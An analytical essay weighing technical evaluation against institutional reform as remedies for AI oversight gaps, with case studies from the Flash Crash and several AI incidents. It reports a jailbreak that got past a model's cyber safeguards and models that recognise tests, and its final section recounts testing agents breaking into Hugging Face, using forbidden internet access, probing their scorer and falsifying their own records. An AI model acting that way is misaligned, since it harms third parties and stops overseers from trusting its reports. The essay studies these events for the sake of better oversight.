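# Whether gaps in AI oversight call for technical evaluation or institutional reform

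## What AI oversight is and what the two remedies are

AI oversight means observing and judging what an AI system or its developer does, and being able to impose a correction. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An oversight gap exists when the responsible body fails to see, understand or correct a harm or hazard in time. Gaps tend to open when AI systems change too fast or are too complex for their supervisors to understand. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is harder to understand why they act as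 they do.

One broad remedy is to measure AI systems better and publish the results. The other is to build or strengthen institutions that can interpret the results and act on them.

### Bovens's three conditions

Political scientists usually discuss these matters as questions of accountability. Mark Bovens gives a widely applicable definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify some conduct, and a forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must give the forum information about the conduct. The forum must be able to debate it with the actor, including whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. The forum must also be able to pass a judgement that may have consequences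 for the actor.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes accountability from "non-committal provision of information". He defines consequences broadly, so they can include a fine, a veto, a call for a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement but usually cannot end it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since a document can be public without any particular forum examining it.

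In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or an organisation. An AI developer can have the virtue by being scrupulously open, even if no forum can hold it to account.

Bovens wrote about public authorities, so writers on AI have had to decide who the actor is. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI system itself as the actor and finds that too often nobody can question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the three conditions to whole governance arrangements and requires that the debate take place before a competent body, which must be able to understand the answers as well as ask questions as Bovens's forum does. Rost's example of a regime that meets all three conditions is the US Food and Drug Administration's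 regulation of medical devices that contain AI. Reviews before marketing and a database of adverse events provide the information, advisory committees provide the debate, and the agency can issue recalls or withdraw a device's authorisation. For frontier models the natural actor is the developer, since a company can answer questions and pay fines. The company must explain the model's behaviour as part of its own conduct.

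### One model release in five steps

In practice the three conditions break down into five steps. Someone has to observe the system, interpret what they see, decide what to do, enforce the decision, and correct the fault. The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 went through all five in about three weeks. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, the model's developer, which had an interest in how the events were portrayed. The main dates match those in *AISN #76*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

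Observation began before Fable 5's release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon did find a narrower way round the safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the finding.

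The government saw the bypass as a threat to national security, while Anthropic concluded that it gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company also pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone acts.

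On 12 June, the government decided to put Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, and it enforced the controls immediately. Anthropic disputed the grounds and complained that the government's letter lacked specifics, but it complied by cutting off all users because it could not check their nationality. To correct the problem, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The US Commerce Department's testing unit, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated both the old and new safeguards, as Jacobs also reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. The government lifted the controls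 on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model became available again the next day.

The attacks before release, Amazon's discovery, Anthropic's comparison with other models, and CAISI's check of the repair all involved testing and produced information. The comparison also helped with interpretation, because it was relevant to how much the bypass added to what weaker models already offered. But the results did not establish how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a product, and withdrawing one takes a separate decision.

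| Step | Bovens's condition | What a test can contribute | What people or institutions must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information | The observation itself, for hazards within the test's scope | Access to the model; reports of events outside any test |
| Interpret | Debate | Comparisons, for example with weaker models | A view of how much danger is too much |
| Decide | Judgement | Evidence | Authority to choose a response |
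| Enforce | Consequences | Nothing | Legal power, or some other hold over the developer |
| Correct | Consequences | A retest of the repair | The repair |

The sequence can also stop before a fix is verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI was unable to run the tests needed to verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model on its own judgement.

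### Terms for the two remedies

A technical evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, AISI had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Benchmarks are evaluations that use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare systems. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) mentions the bar exam, which serves as a proxy for legal reasoning. In red teaming, which has no fixed list of tasks, a team plays the attacker in a controlled setting and looks for flaws. AISI spent six hours doing this with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Evaluators can also run a controlled trial, which compares outcomes with and without the system. The paper cites a 2023 RAND study of plans for biological attacks, which found that plans made with a language model's help were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone.

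A disclosure rule requires publishing or reporting information such as test results, safety plans or incidents. Since January 2026, for example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a developer or system against a stated standard. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of compliance with its own frontier AI law.

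Institutional reform changes who has the staff, access, independence or legal power to oversee AI, whether in an existing body or a new one. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The mildest kind of institutional reform is capacity building, which gives a body more staff, skills, tools, money or access, but not necessarily new legal powers. OpenAI asked for capacity building when it urged policymakers to put more money into the US testing unit, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

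Evaluation and audit are easy to confuse, partly because auditors may use evaluations. Developers routinely evaluate their own models, but an audit, as defined here, must be done by someone outside the company. The voluntary accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides, according to AP, for both internal and external auditors, but only the external ones would conduct audits in this sense. Audits and evaluations can also examine different things. An auditor might establish that a company ignored its own published safety plan without testing any model, while an evaluator might measure a model's hacking ability without judging it against a pass mark.

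A government body can also have the technical capacity to evaluate AI without the legal power to act on the results, or the reverse. By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, but Transformer had complained in April that companies had no obligation to heed what government testers found. The Kill Switch bill would give Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns, but that power does not by itself bring in people who can tell when to use it. Under the bill, the department would consult Commerce and intelligence officials first.

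That bill would also strengthen an existing body rather than create a new one. The September accord, by contrast, provides for a new independent committee to supervise the companies' internal control teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the committee should meet by 31 January 2027. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it is not a new body and remains a Commerce Department unit. The word "reform" does not imply improvement. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This alters the unit's independence whether or not one approves.

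### Who oversees frontier models in late 2026

No single body oversees AI. Developers test their own models and mostly decide when to release them. Under the September accord, they have promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. Two government units, CAISSI in the United States and AISI in Britain, test models before release, but they depend on others for access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a voluntary federal testing framework in August without disclosing the document. The mandatory schemes before Congress have not become law. Among US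 states, California's law is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has added its audit requirement. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Private evaluators, such as the outside organisations that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its release, also test models, usually with the developer's cooperation.

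### The two arguments

The case for better measurement, here the evaluation argument, runs as follows.

- E1: People can measure the hazards.
- E2: The measurement stays valid once it becomes known.
- E3: Published results lead to action.
- Conclusion: better evaluation and disclosure close the oversight gap.

E1 concerns observation, the first of the five steps. It claims that a dangerous ability or tendency will show up in some test that people know how to build. E2 adds that the result remains trustworthy when developers can prepare for the test and when models have evaluation awareness. This is the ability to recognise that they are being tested, and it may change how they behave. E3 has to cover everything that happens after observation. Customers, investors, legislators or existing regulators must read the results and respond to them, but the argument does not specify which.

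The institution argument locates the shortage elsewhere.

- I1: What is missing is a body able to understand and act.
- I2: Governments can build or strengthen such a body in time.
- I3: The body will serve the public.
- Conclusion: institutional reform closes the oversight gap.

I1 is the diagnosis that the scarce things are legal power and interpretive capacity. Interpretive capacity is an institution's ability to turn information about a system into a sound judgement in time to act on it. I2 is the claim that legislation and recruitment can keep up with the technology. I3 rules out regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

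Few writers argue only for technical evaluation or only for institutional reform. Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, emphasized evaluation, calling independent measurement science "essential to understanding frontier AI" in a statement quoted by The Decoder. Ho and colleagues also start from evaluation. They want AI governance to rest on continuous testing with a basis in law, but they say such testing will not produce meaningful oversight until the evaluators' problems of independence and resources are solved.

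On the institutional side, Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that frontier developers should not decide whether their own models are safe to release, though he praises companies for letting outsiders test them. Rost thinks disclosure can fix the secrecy around a simple sentencing tool but is less effective for frontier models that detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Rost presents this as a hypothesis based on six cases that a single analyst rated, and still holds that overseers must be able to evaluate the systems themselves.

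Others openly combine the two remedies. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the means to verify the companies' claims. In the case of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a common scale for scoring jailbreaks and also said that government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute.

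## How speed and complexity outrun the capacity to interpret

The argument for institutional reform starts from the premise that institutions are short of legal power and interpretive capacity. Legal power is fairly easy to check, since a statute either grants it or does not. It is harder to tell whether an institution has interpretive capacity, because it can fall short by judging badly or too late.

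### Data, power and skill are not enough

An oversight body can have access to data, the technical skill to understand it and the legal power to act on its judgement, and still lack interpretive capacity. This happened in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. American courts can compel companies to hand over evidence, hear expert witnesses and order a company to change its business. Yet in 2001 a federal appeals court was judging conduct from six years earlier, a period that the judges wrote "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The law professor Gary Marchant recounts in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that they had to consider what to do about software that was already obsolete.

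While the Microsoft judgement came late, *The dog and the frisbee*, a paper by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), describes a different problem among bank supervisors before the 2008 financial crisis. British banks' regulatory returns had about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. The number of UK financial supervisors rose almost forty-fold after 1979, when the Bank of England gained statutory responsibility for supervision, and some regulators had doctorates in physics. Even so, Haldane and Madouros write, "No regulator had the foresight to predict the financial crisis". The totals date from after the crisis, but the growth had begun decades before it.

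Those supervisors may not have had the skill. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on a lack of it. Basel II, a 2004 international accord on how much capital banks must hold, required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. Engin and colleagues argue that regulators could not tell whether the models did what the banks claimed. Basel II was new when the crisis struck, so it can explain only part of the failure, although regulators had let banks use their own models for market risk since 1996. If Engin and colleagues are right, the supervisors had data and power but not skill, which makes the Microsoft case the clearer example.

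Engin and colleagues list six things a governing body must be able to do with digital systems: use them, understand them, inspect them, contest their operators' claims, enforce standards, and adapt as the systems change. Interpretive capacity is roughly the ability to understand, inspect and contest quickly enough to matter. Engin and colleagues also distinguish technical literacy from the ability to ask suppliers the right questions. An agency with many good programmers can still buy a system without specifying what its inspectors will need to see.

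### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Marchant's chapter is a standard statement of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. He divides the problem into two parts: legislators write rules as if the world will not change, and legal institutions are getting slower.

Marchant's example of the static rule is the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Congress set increasingly onerous requirements for states that missed the existing ozone standard of 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. But the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years. When the EPA changed it in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and years of lawsuits and revisions followed. Marchant argues that the law is also slow because legislatures tend to act only in rare periods after a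 disaster, agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts follow precedent by design.

Marchant calls some of his evidence anecdotal and acknowledges that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has slowed. He measures the speed of technology mostly by counting things like patents, journals and transistors, rather than problems that need a legal answer.

The pacing problem can also arise when regulators interpret new science correctly but lack the power to act on it. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists later learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses. The FDA and the EPA understood this and tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

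In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues for governing AI through soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that nobody can enforce directly. He reports that he and a colleague collected 634 AI soft law programmes, about two-thirds of which had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Soft law can produce a rule sooner, but somebody still has to work out whether a given system complies.

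Some other remedies for the pacing problem would give interpreters more work. One is to replace detailed rules with broad principles that companies apply to new situations themselves, which Ruth Carter and Marchant discuss in a chapter of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Principles go out of date more slowly than rules, but the regulator needs more information and cooperation from companies to judge compliance.

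David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Andrew Askland makes a similar point in his introduction to the Marchant, Allenby and Herkert volume. He writes that technologies become "locked in" to other economic and technical systems, after which the law may struggle to prescribe even an obviously better alternative. He wants lawmakers to follow a technology from its early stages, though he recognises that this might hold back its development with conventions that will soon be obsolete.

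The difficulty of acting late, which is one half of the dilemma, varies widely across AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it almost at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after release. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and other people have copied them, nobody can recall the model. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around a model will also resist losing it.

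### How a review queue grows

A small shortfall in interpretation can become a long delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supervisory body receives 30 significant system changes a month and can interpret 20. Assume also that every change takes equal effort and that staff deal with them in order of arrival.

Suppose 30 changes arrive each month and the oversight body's staff can interpret 20. The backlog grows by 10 a month, so after a year 120 changes are waiting and a new arrival must wait six months. If developers replace their systems every two months, the finished review describes a system that is three versions old. In general, if *a* changes arrive each month and the body can interpret *c* of them, the backlog after *t* months is (*a* − *c*)*t* and the wait is that number divided by *c*, which keeps growing as long as *a* is greater than *c*.

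Faster testing alone does not help. Suppose engineers cut the time for each test from two weeks to two days. The oversight body gets the results earlier, but its staff still interpret 20 a month. If the faster tests also detect changes that would have gone unnoticed before, the backlog of uninterpreted results grows faster.

| Situation | Changes arriving per month | Changes interpreted per month | Waiting after a year | Wait for a new arrival |
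|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 20 | 120 | 6 months |
| Faster tests, same findings | 30 | 20 | 120 | 6 months |
| Faster tests, more findings | 40 | 20 | 240 | 12 months |
| More interpreters from the start | 30 | 30 | 0 | None |

Hiring is less effective if it comes late. If a body reaches 30 interpretations a month only after the first year, the queue stops growing but the backlog of 120 remains. The body would need to complete 40 a month for another year to clear that backlog.

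The body could also review fewer changes. It could skip any change to a system that the developer has since replaced, which would keep the reviews current but leave a third of all changes unreviewed. It could instead review only the 20 most serious changes each month. A sensible supervisor would probably do this, but deciding which changes are serious is itself interpretation, and a hasty selection may leave out the change that matters.

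Advocates of technical evaluation can reasonably reply that better tests would let staff interpret more changes. A result with an agreed threshold takes less time to judge than one whose meaning is disputed. The common scale for scoring jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 episode would help in this way. Faster tests also shorten delays caused by the testing itself. But no review of this kind would be quick enough to catch a failure that is over within an hour, like the 2010 Flash Crash in US share prices.

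### Must a supervisor be as complex as what it supervises?

Complexity makes each change harder to understand, but in the queue every change counts as equally hard. Two well-known theories appear to imply opposite advice for supervisors about complexity.

The older one comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it about. If the regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes, so it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula:

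V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of different possibilities, measured here on a logarithmic scale. E is the outcome, D the disturbances and R the regulator's responses. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without a response, as thick walls keep a house warm without anyone adjusting the heating. With 16 kinds of fault (4 bits) and 4 responses (2 bits), subtracting leaves 2 bits, so even the best regulator will leave four different outcomes instead of the intended one. A buffer worth 1 bit would reduce the four to two.

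Ashby's slogan, as reproduced by the Cybernetics Society, was "only variety can destroy variety". In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he related his law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. By analogy, an overseer is a channel of limited capacity, and errors beyond that capacity get through.

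Applied to AI, the law suggests that supervisors should have varied expertise and many possible responses. The export controls on Fable 5 were a blunt response that cut off everyone's access because of one narrow bypass. A power to restrict a single function might have suited the problem better.

But Principia Cybernetica rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller must always match the variety of what it controls, because that version leaves out K. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

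Haldane and Madouros go further and argue that complex systems often call for simple rules. A Bank of England summary of their speech quotes the line "you do not fight complexity with complexity". They argue this partly because gathering and weighing information takes a lot of resources, and partly because a model with many parameters and little data fits the noise in that data and then predicts badly, which is called overfitting. Basel I, agreed in 1988, took 30 pages and used five risk weights. Under the later accords, a large bank's calculations could involve millions of parameters, estimated from a few decades of data at most. Haldane and Madouros cite a study of investment strategies in which a complex method needed about 250 years of data to beat simply dividing the money equally.

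They then tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 failed or needed government intervention. The official measure of safety, which divides a bank's capital by its assets weighted for risk, was similar for the failed banks and the survivors. The leverage ratio, a cruder measure that divides capital by total assets without any weights, was on average 1.2 percentage points lower in the banks that failed, a statistically significant difference.

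The result reversed for some 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted measure predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may operate in a simpler environment, where complicated rules work better. Or the leverage ratio may have stopped being a useful predictor because US regulators already enforced it, which encouraged banks to meet it while buying riskier assets. To judge between the two, they tested whether a complicated rule predicts failure better than a simple one among these banks. With data from only 100 banks, a model using five indicators predicted failures worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks it beat the average, but a single measure of liquidity still did better.

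The simple measure predicted well even among simple banks, which weakens the first explanation and gives some support to the second, which is more troubling for AI. Banks had spent years adapting their business to the risk-weighted measure, while many of the large banks outside the United States had faced no binding leverage rule. The simple measure may have done well partly because few banks had a reason to game it yet.

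An AI supervisor who followed Haldane and Madouros would choose a few crude indicators, such as the computing power used in training or the number of serious incidents, and attach fixed consequences to them. The statistical argument for this is strong, because evaluators can run the same test thousands of times but have very few cases that link a test score to a later harm. They therefore have little basis for an elaborate weighted index of danger. The weakness is that developers could train dangerous models with less computing power or report fewer incidents.

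Simple rules would not remove the need for interpretive capacity either. Haldane and Madouros say that such rules rely heavily on the decision-maker's judgement, which comes from experience. AI supervisors have had only a few years to gain that experience. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reports that Haldane was offering bankers simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform of the industry, so some readers were wrong to think the plan was simply to have fewer supervisors. De Gregorio (2012), responding to the speech, was more worried about the agencies themselves. He argued that new staff look for new risks to justify their work, and then the agency asks for more staff.

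The two theories conflict less once the structural reform is considered. In Ashby's formula, a supervisor can improve outcomes by adding responses, reducing disturbances or adding buffers. Breaking up a complicated bank reduces disturbances, and limiting what an AI system can access would do the same. If a model has no access to a hospital's records, its supervisor does not have to anticipate the ways it could alter them. Where society wants AI systems to have wide access, this option is mostly unavailable, and the need for more responses becomes harder to avoid.

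### Do AI systems change between reviews?

Security analysts Anna Corsaro and Daniel Djouder think the problem is more fundamental than slow reviews. In HSToday's *The Institutional Blind Spot*, they argue that AI systems continuously reorganise their internal workings after deployment, so audits and certificates describe a system that no longer exists, and institutions mistake compliance for safety.

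Many deployed AI models have fixed weights between updates, so it is wrong to claim that AI models in general rearrange themselves while in use. Answering a user's question does not change the weights, and the same model processes the next question. Some systems do keep learning from new data while in use, and the claim fits those better. But Corsaro and Djouder's only case is the US Federal Aviation Administration's system for sending safety notices to pilots, which is not a learning system. In January 2023 a corrupted file brought it down, which disrupted more than 11,000 flights. The outage is evidence that reviewers can miss how a system fails under load, but not that software rearranges itself.

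Still, a system can change a lot while its model stays the same. A developer can alter the software around the model. When Anthropic added a new classifier, which is a separate program, to Fable 5, users began to get refusals they would not have got before. A business can connect a model to its email or payment system, and then a mistake that would once have produced only a bad paragraph can send money to the wrong account. Users also discover new prompting techniques, as Amazon's researchers did.

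A system's surroundings can also change. A model trained to recognise fraud will miss more of it as criminals change their methods, even if the model stays the same. Engin and colleagues add that the same system can need different oversight in a different institution or at a different scale, even if the technology hasn't changed. A tool that one office uses to flag doubtful benefit claims for a caseworker poses a different problem when a national agency uses it to stop payments.

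These changes call for different kinds of monitoring. A developer knows when it updates a model or a classifier, and a business knows when it connects a new tool, so a supervisor can require them to report it. Repeating an old test after a model update may reveal a difference, but testing the model alone will probably miss a new connection to a payment system. Nobody files a report when users work out a new trick or fraudsters change their habits, so somebody also has to monitor the system in use. Corsaro and Djouder are therefore right that a periodic audit can go out of date before the next one, although the reason they give is wrong for most current models.

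### Overseers who lose practice

An overloaded body could speed up by letting AI systems do some of the interpreting. Engin and colleagues recommend a version of this in which automated tools monitor systems at a scale no human staff could manage, while people make the judgements that someone must be accountable for. If such tools let the body in the example complete 30 interpretations a month instead of 20, its queue would stop growing.

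The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, raises the serious objection that people stay competent to oversee a task by doing it themselves, and the AI system now does it for them. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what is missing from them. As the system improves, the reviewer does less work unaided and finds it harder to notice the occasional error.

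The evidence is stronger for automation bias, the habit of trusting a system that is usually right, than for the claim that skill fades over years of reviewing. In the flight-simulator studies that the article mentions, pilots made errors about 55% of the time in some scenarios when an automated aid failed, although they had the information to catch the problem in front of them. Automation bias can affect even someone whose skills are intact. The claim about fading skill rests on the lawyer and similar hypothetical cases, and according to the article, Anthropic's own research on how people use AI stops short of predicting widespread deskilling.

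The article also points out that AI systems have overtaken experts on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer about 65% correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. This makes it harder for experts to check a model's answers because the models have improved, and the scores don't show that any expert got worse.

The worry still applies to the queue, because interpretations must be sound as well as quick. If the staff approve whatever the AI tool concludes, the body will record 30 interpretations a month but may make fewer real ones than before. The article proposes that overseers prove they can overrule the system and regularly practise without it, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. But if the staff in the original example spent a tenth of their working hours practising, they would interpret only 18 changes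 a month. After a year, 144 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait eight months.

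## Testing the diagnosis on failures of oversight

If speed and complexity cause oversight gaps, simple systems should rarely have long gaps. In the fast and complex cases, most of the delay should come from the difficulty of working out what happened. Five failures allow a rough test: a stock market crash, two incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools), an Australian welfare scheme and an American sentencing tool.

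### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with US markets already unsettled by the Greek debt crisis, a fund manager started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster whenever trading picked up, even if it picked up because prices were falling. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, and traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes, as the regulator Bart Chilton explained in *Crash Cart* (2010).

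An automatic five-second halt in E-Mini trading gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. A separate crisis in ordinary shares then began at 2.45 and was mostly over by 3 p.m. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2.40 and 3 p.m. More than 98% of them sold within 10% of their 2.40 price, but some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

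The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was responsible for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. They noticed the crash at once and announced a review the same day (SEC, 2010). Their staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and the final *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September, 147 days after a crash that lasted less than half an hour.

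Much of that time went on assembling records. Dozens of regulators spent four months piecing together trading data that the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, kept separately. Some of the data did not match, and some was wrong or inaccessible, according to Thomases in *A Step in the Right Direction*. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group, also blames a lack of tools and data, but it was defending the database that the SEC later set up, so it had a reason to stress the earlier problems. Fast trading produced the huge number of orders that investigators had to trace, but the records were scattered because of how the United States had organised its markets.

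Regulators changed the rules before they had a full explanation. In June 2010 the SEC approved pauses in trading for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail, took far longer. It follows each order across all US exchanges, so that regulators do not have to join up separate records. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the detailed plan in November 2016. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges and FINRA, which had to build it, reported that it was fully in place on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

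An SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal before the crash and that the timing was a coincidence. The gap therefore stayed open for years after the SEC had correctly diagnosed it, partly because the SEC had given the job to the exchanges and FINRA jointly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the audit trail now has 29 owners, an arrangement the SEC considers hard to administer. The owners and brokers also fought over who should pay, and conservative critics objected to the collection of investors' personal data.

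The growth of trading also strained this remedy, mostly by raising its cost. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system handled 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of about $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

The audit trail is still operating. Regulators have used it to investigate insider trading and market manipulation, and it remains the only comprehensive source of its kind, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it and fund it with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data, without the personal information that the SEC has already removed. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had warned in August that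 the transition would probably last until late 2027.

Regulators observed the Flash Crash but lacked the detailed records they needed to interpret it quickly. They decided on trading pauses within weeks, but correcting the gap in their own data took the longest.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. From 11 to 13 July, agents in these tests attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack the next day and announced this on 21 July.

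The victim therefore detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Yet OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed in late May, six weeks before the attack, that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

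This part of the failure could have happened in any large organisation. One team had information that another team needed, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests combined what the two teams knew. OpenAI had also chosen not to run its automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, on these tests. It calculates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then the company knew what behaviour to look for. Even so, the estimate suggests that the agents' reasoning was clear enough for a monitor to flag.

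Complexity mattered more when outsiders tried to explain the attack. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, of what individual agents had done and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained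 small parts that were false, because the agents under test had been experimenting with ways to falsify their own records.

The outside review still added a different account of the agents' motives. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the attack grew mainly from the agents' attempts to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI also reports that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer, so the accounts overlap but emphasise different motives. The difference matters for the remedy because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are trying to make it look legitimate.

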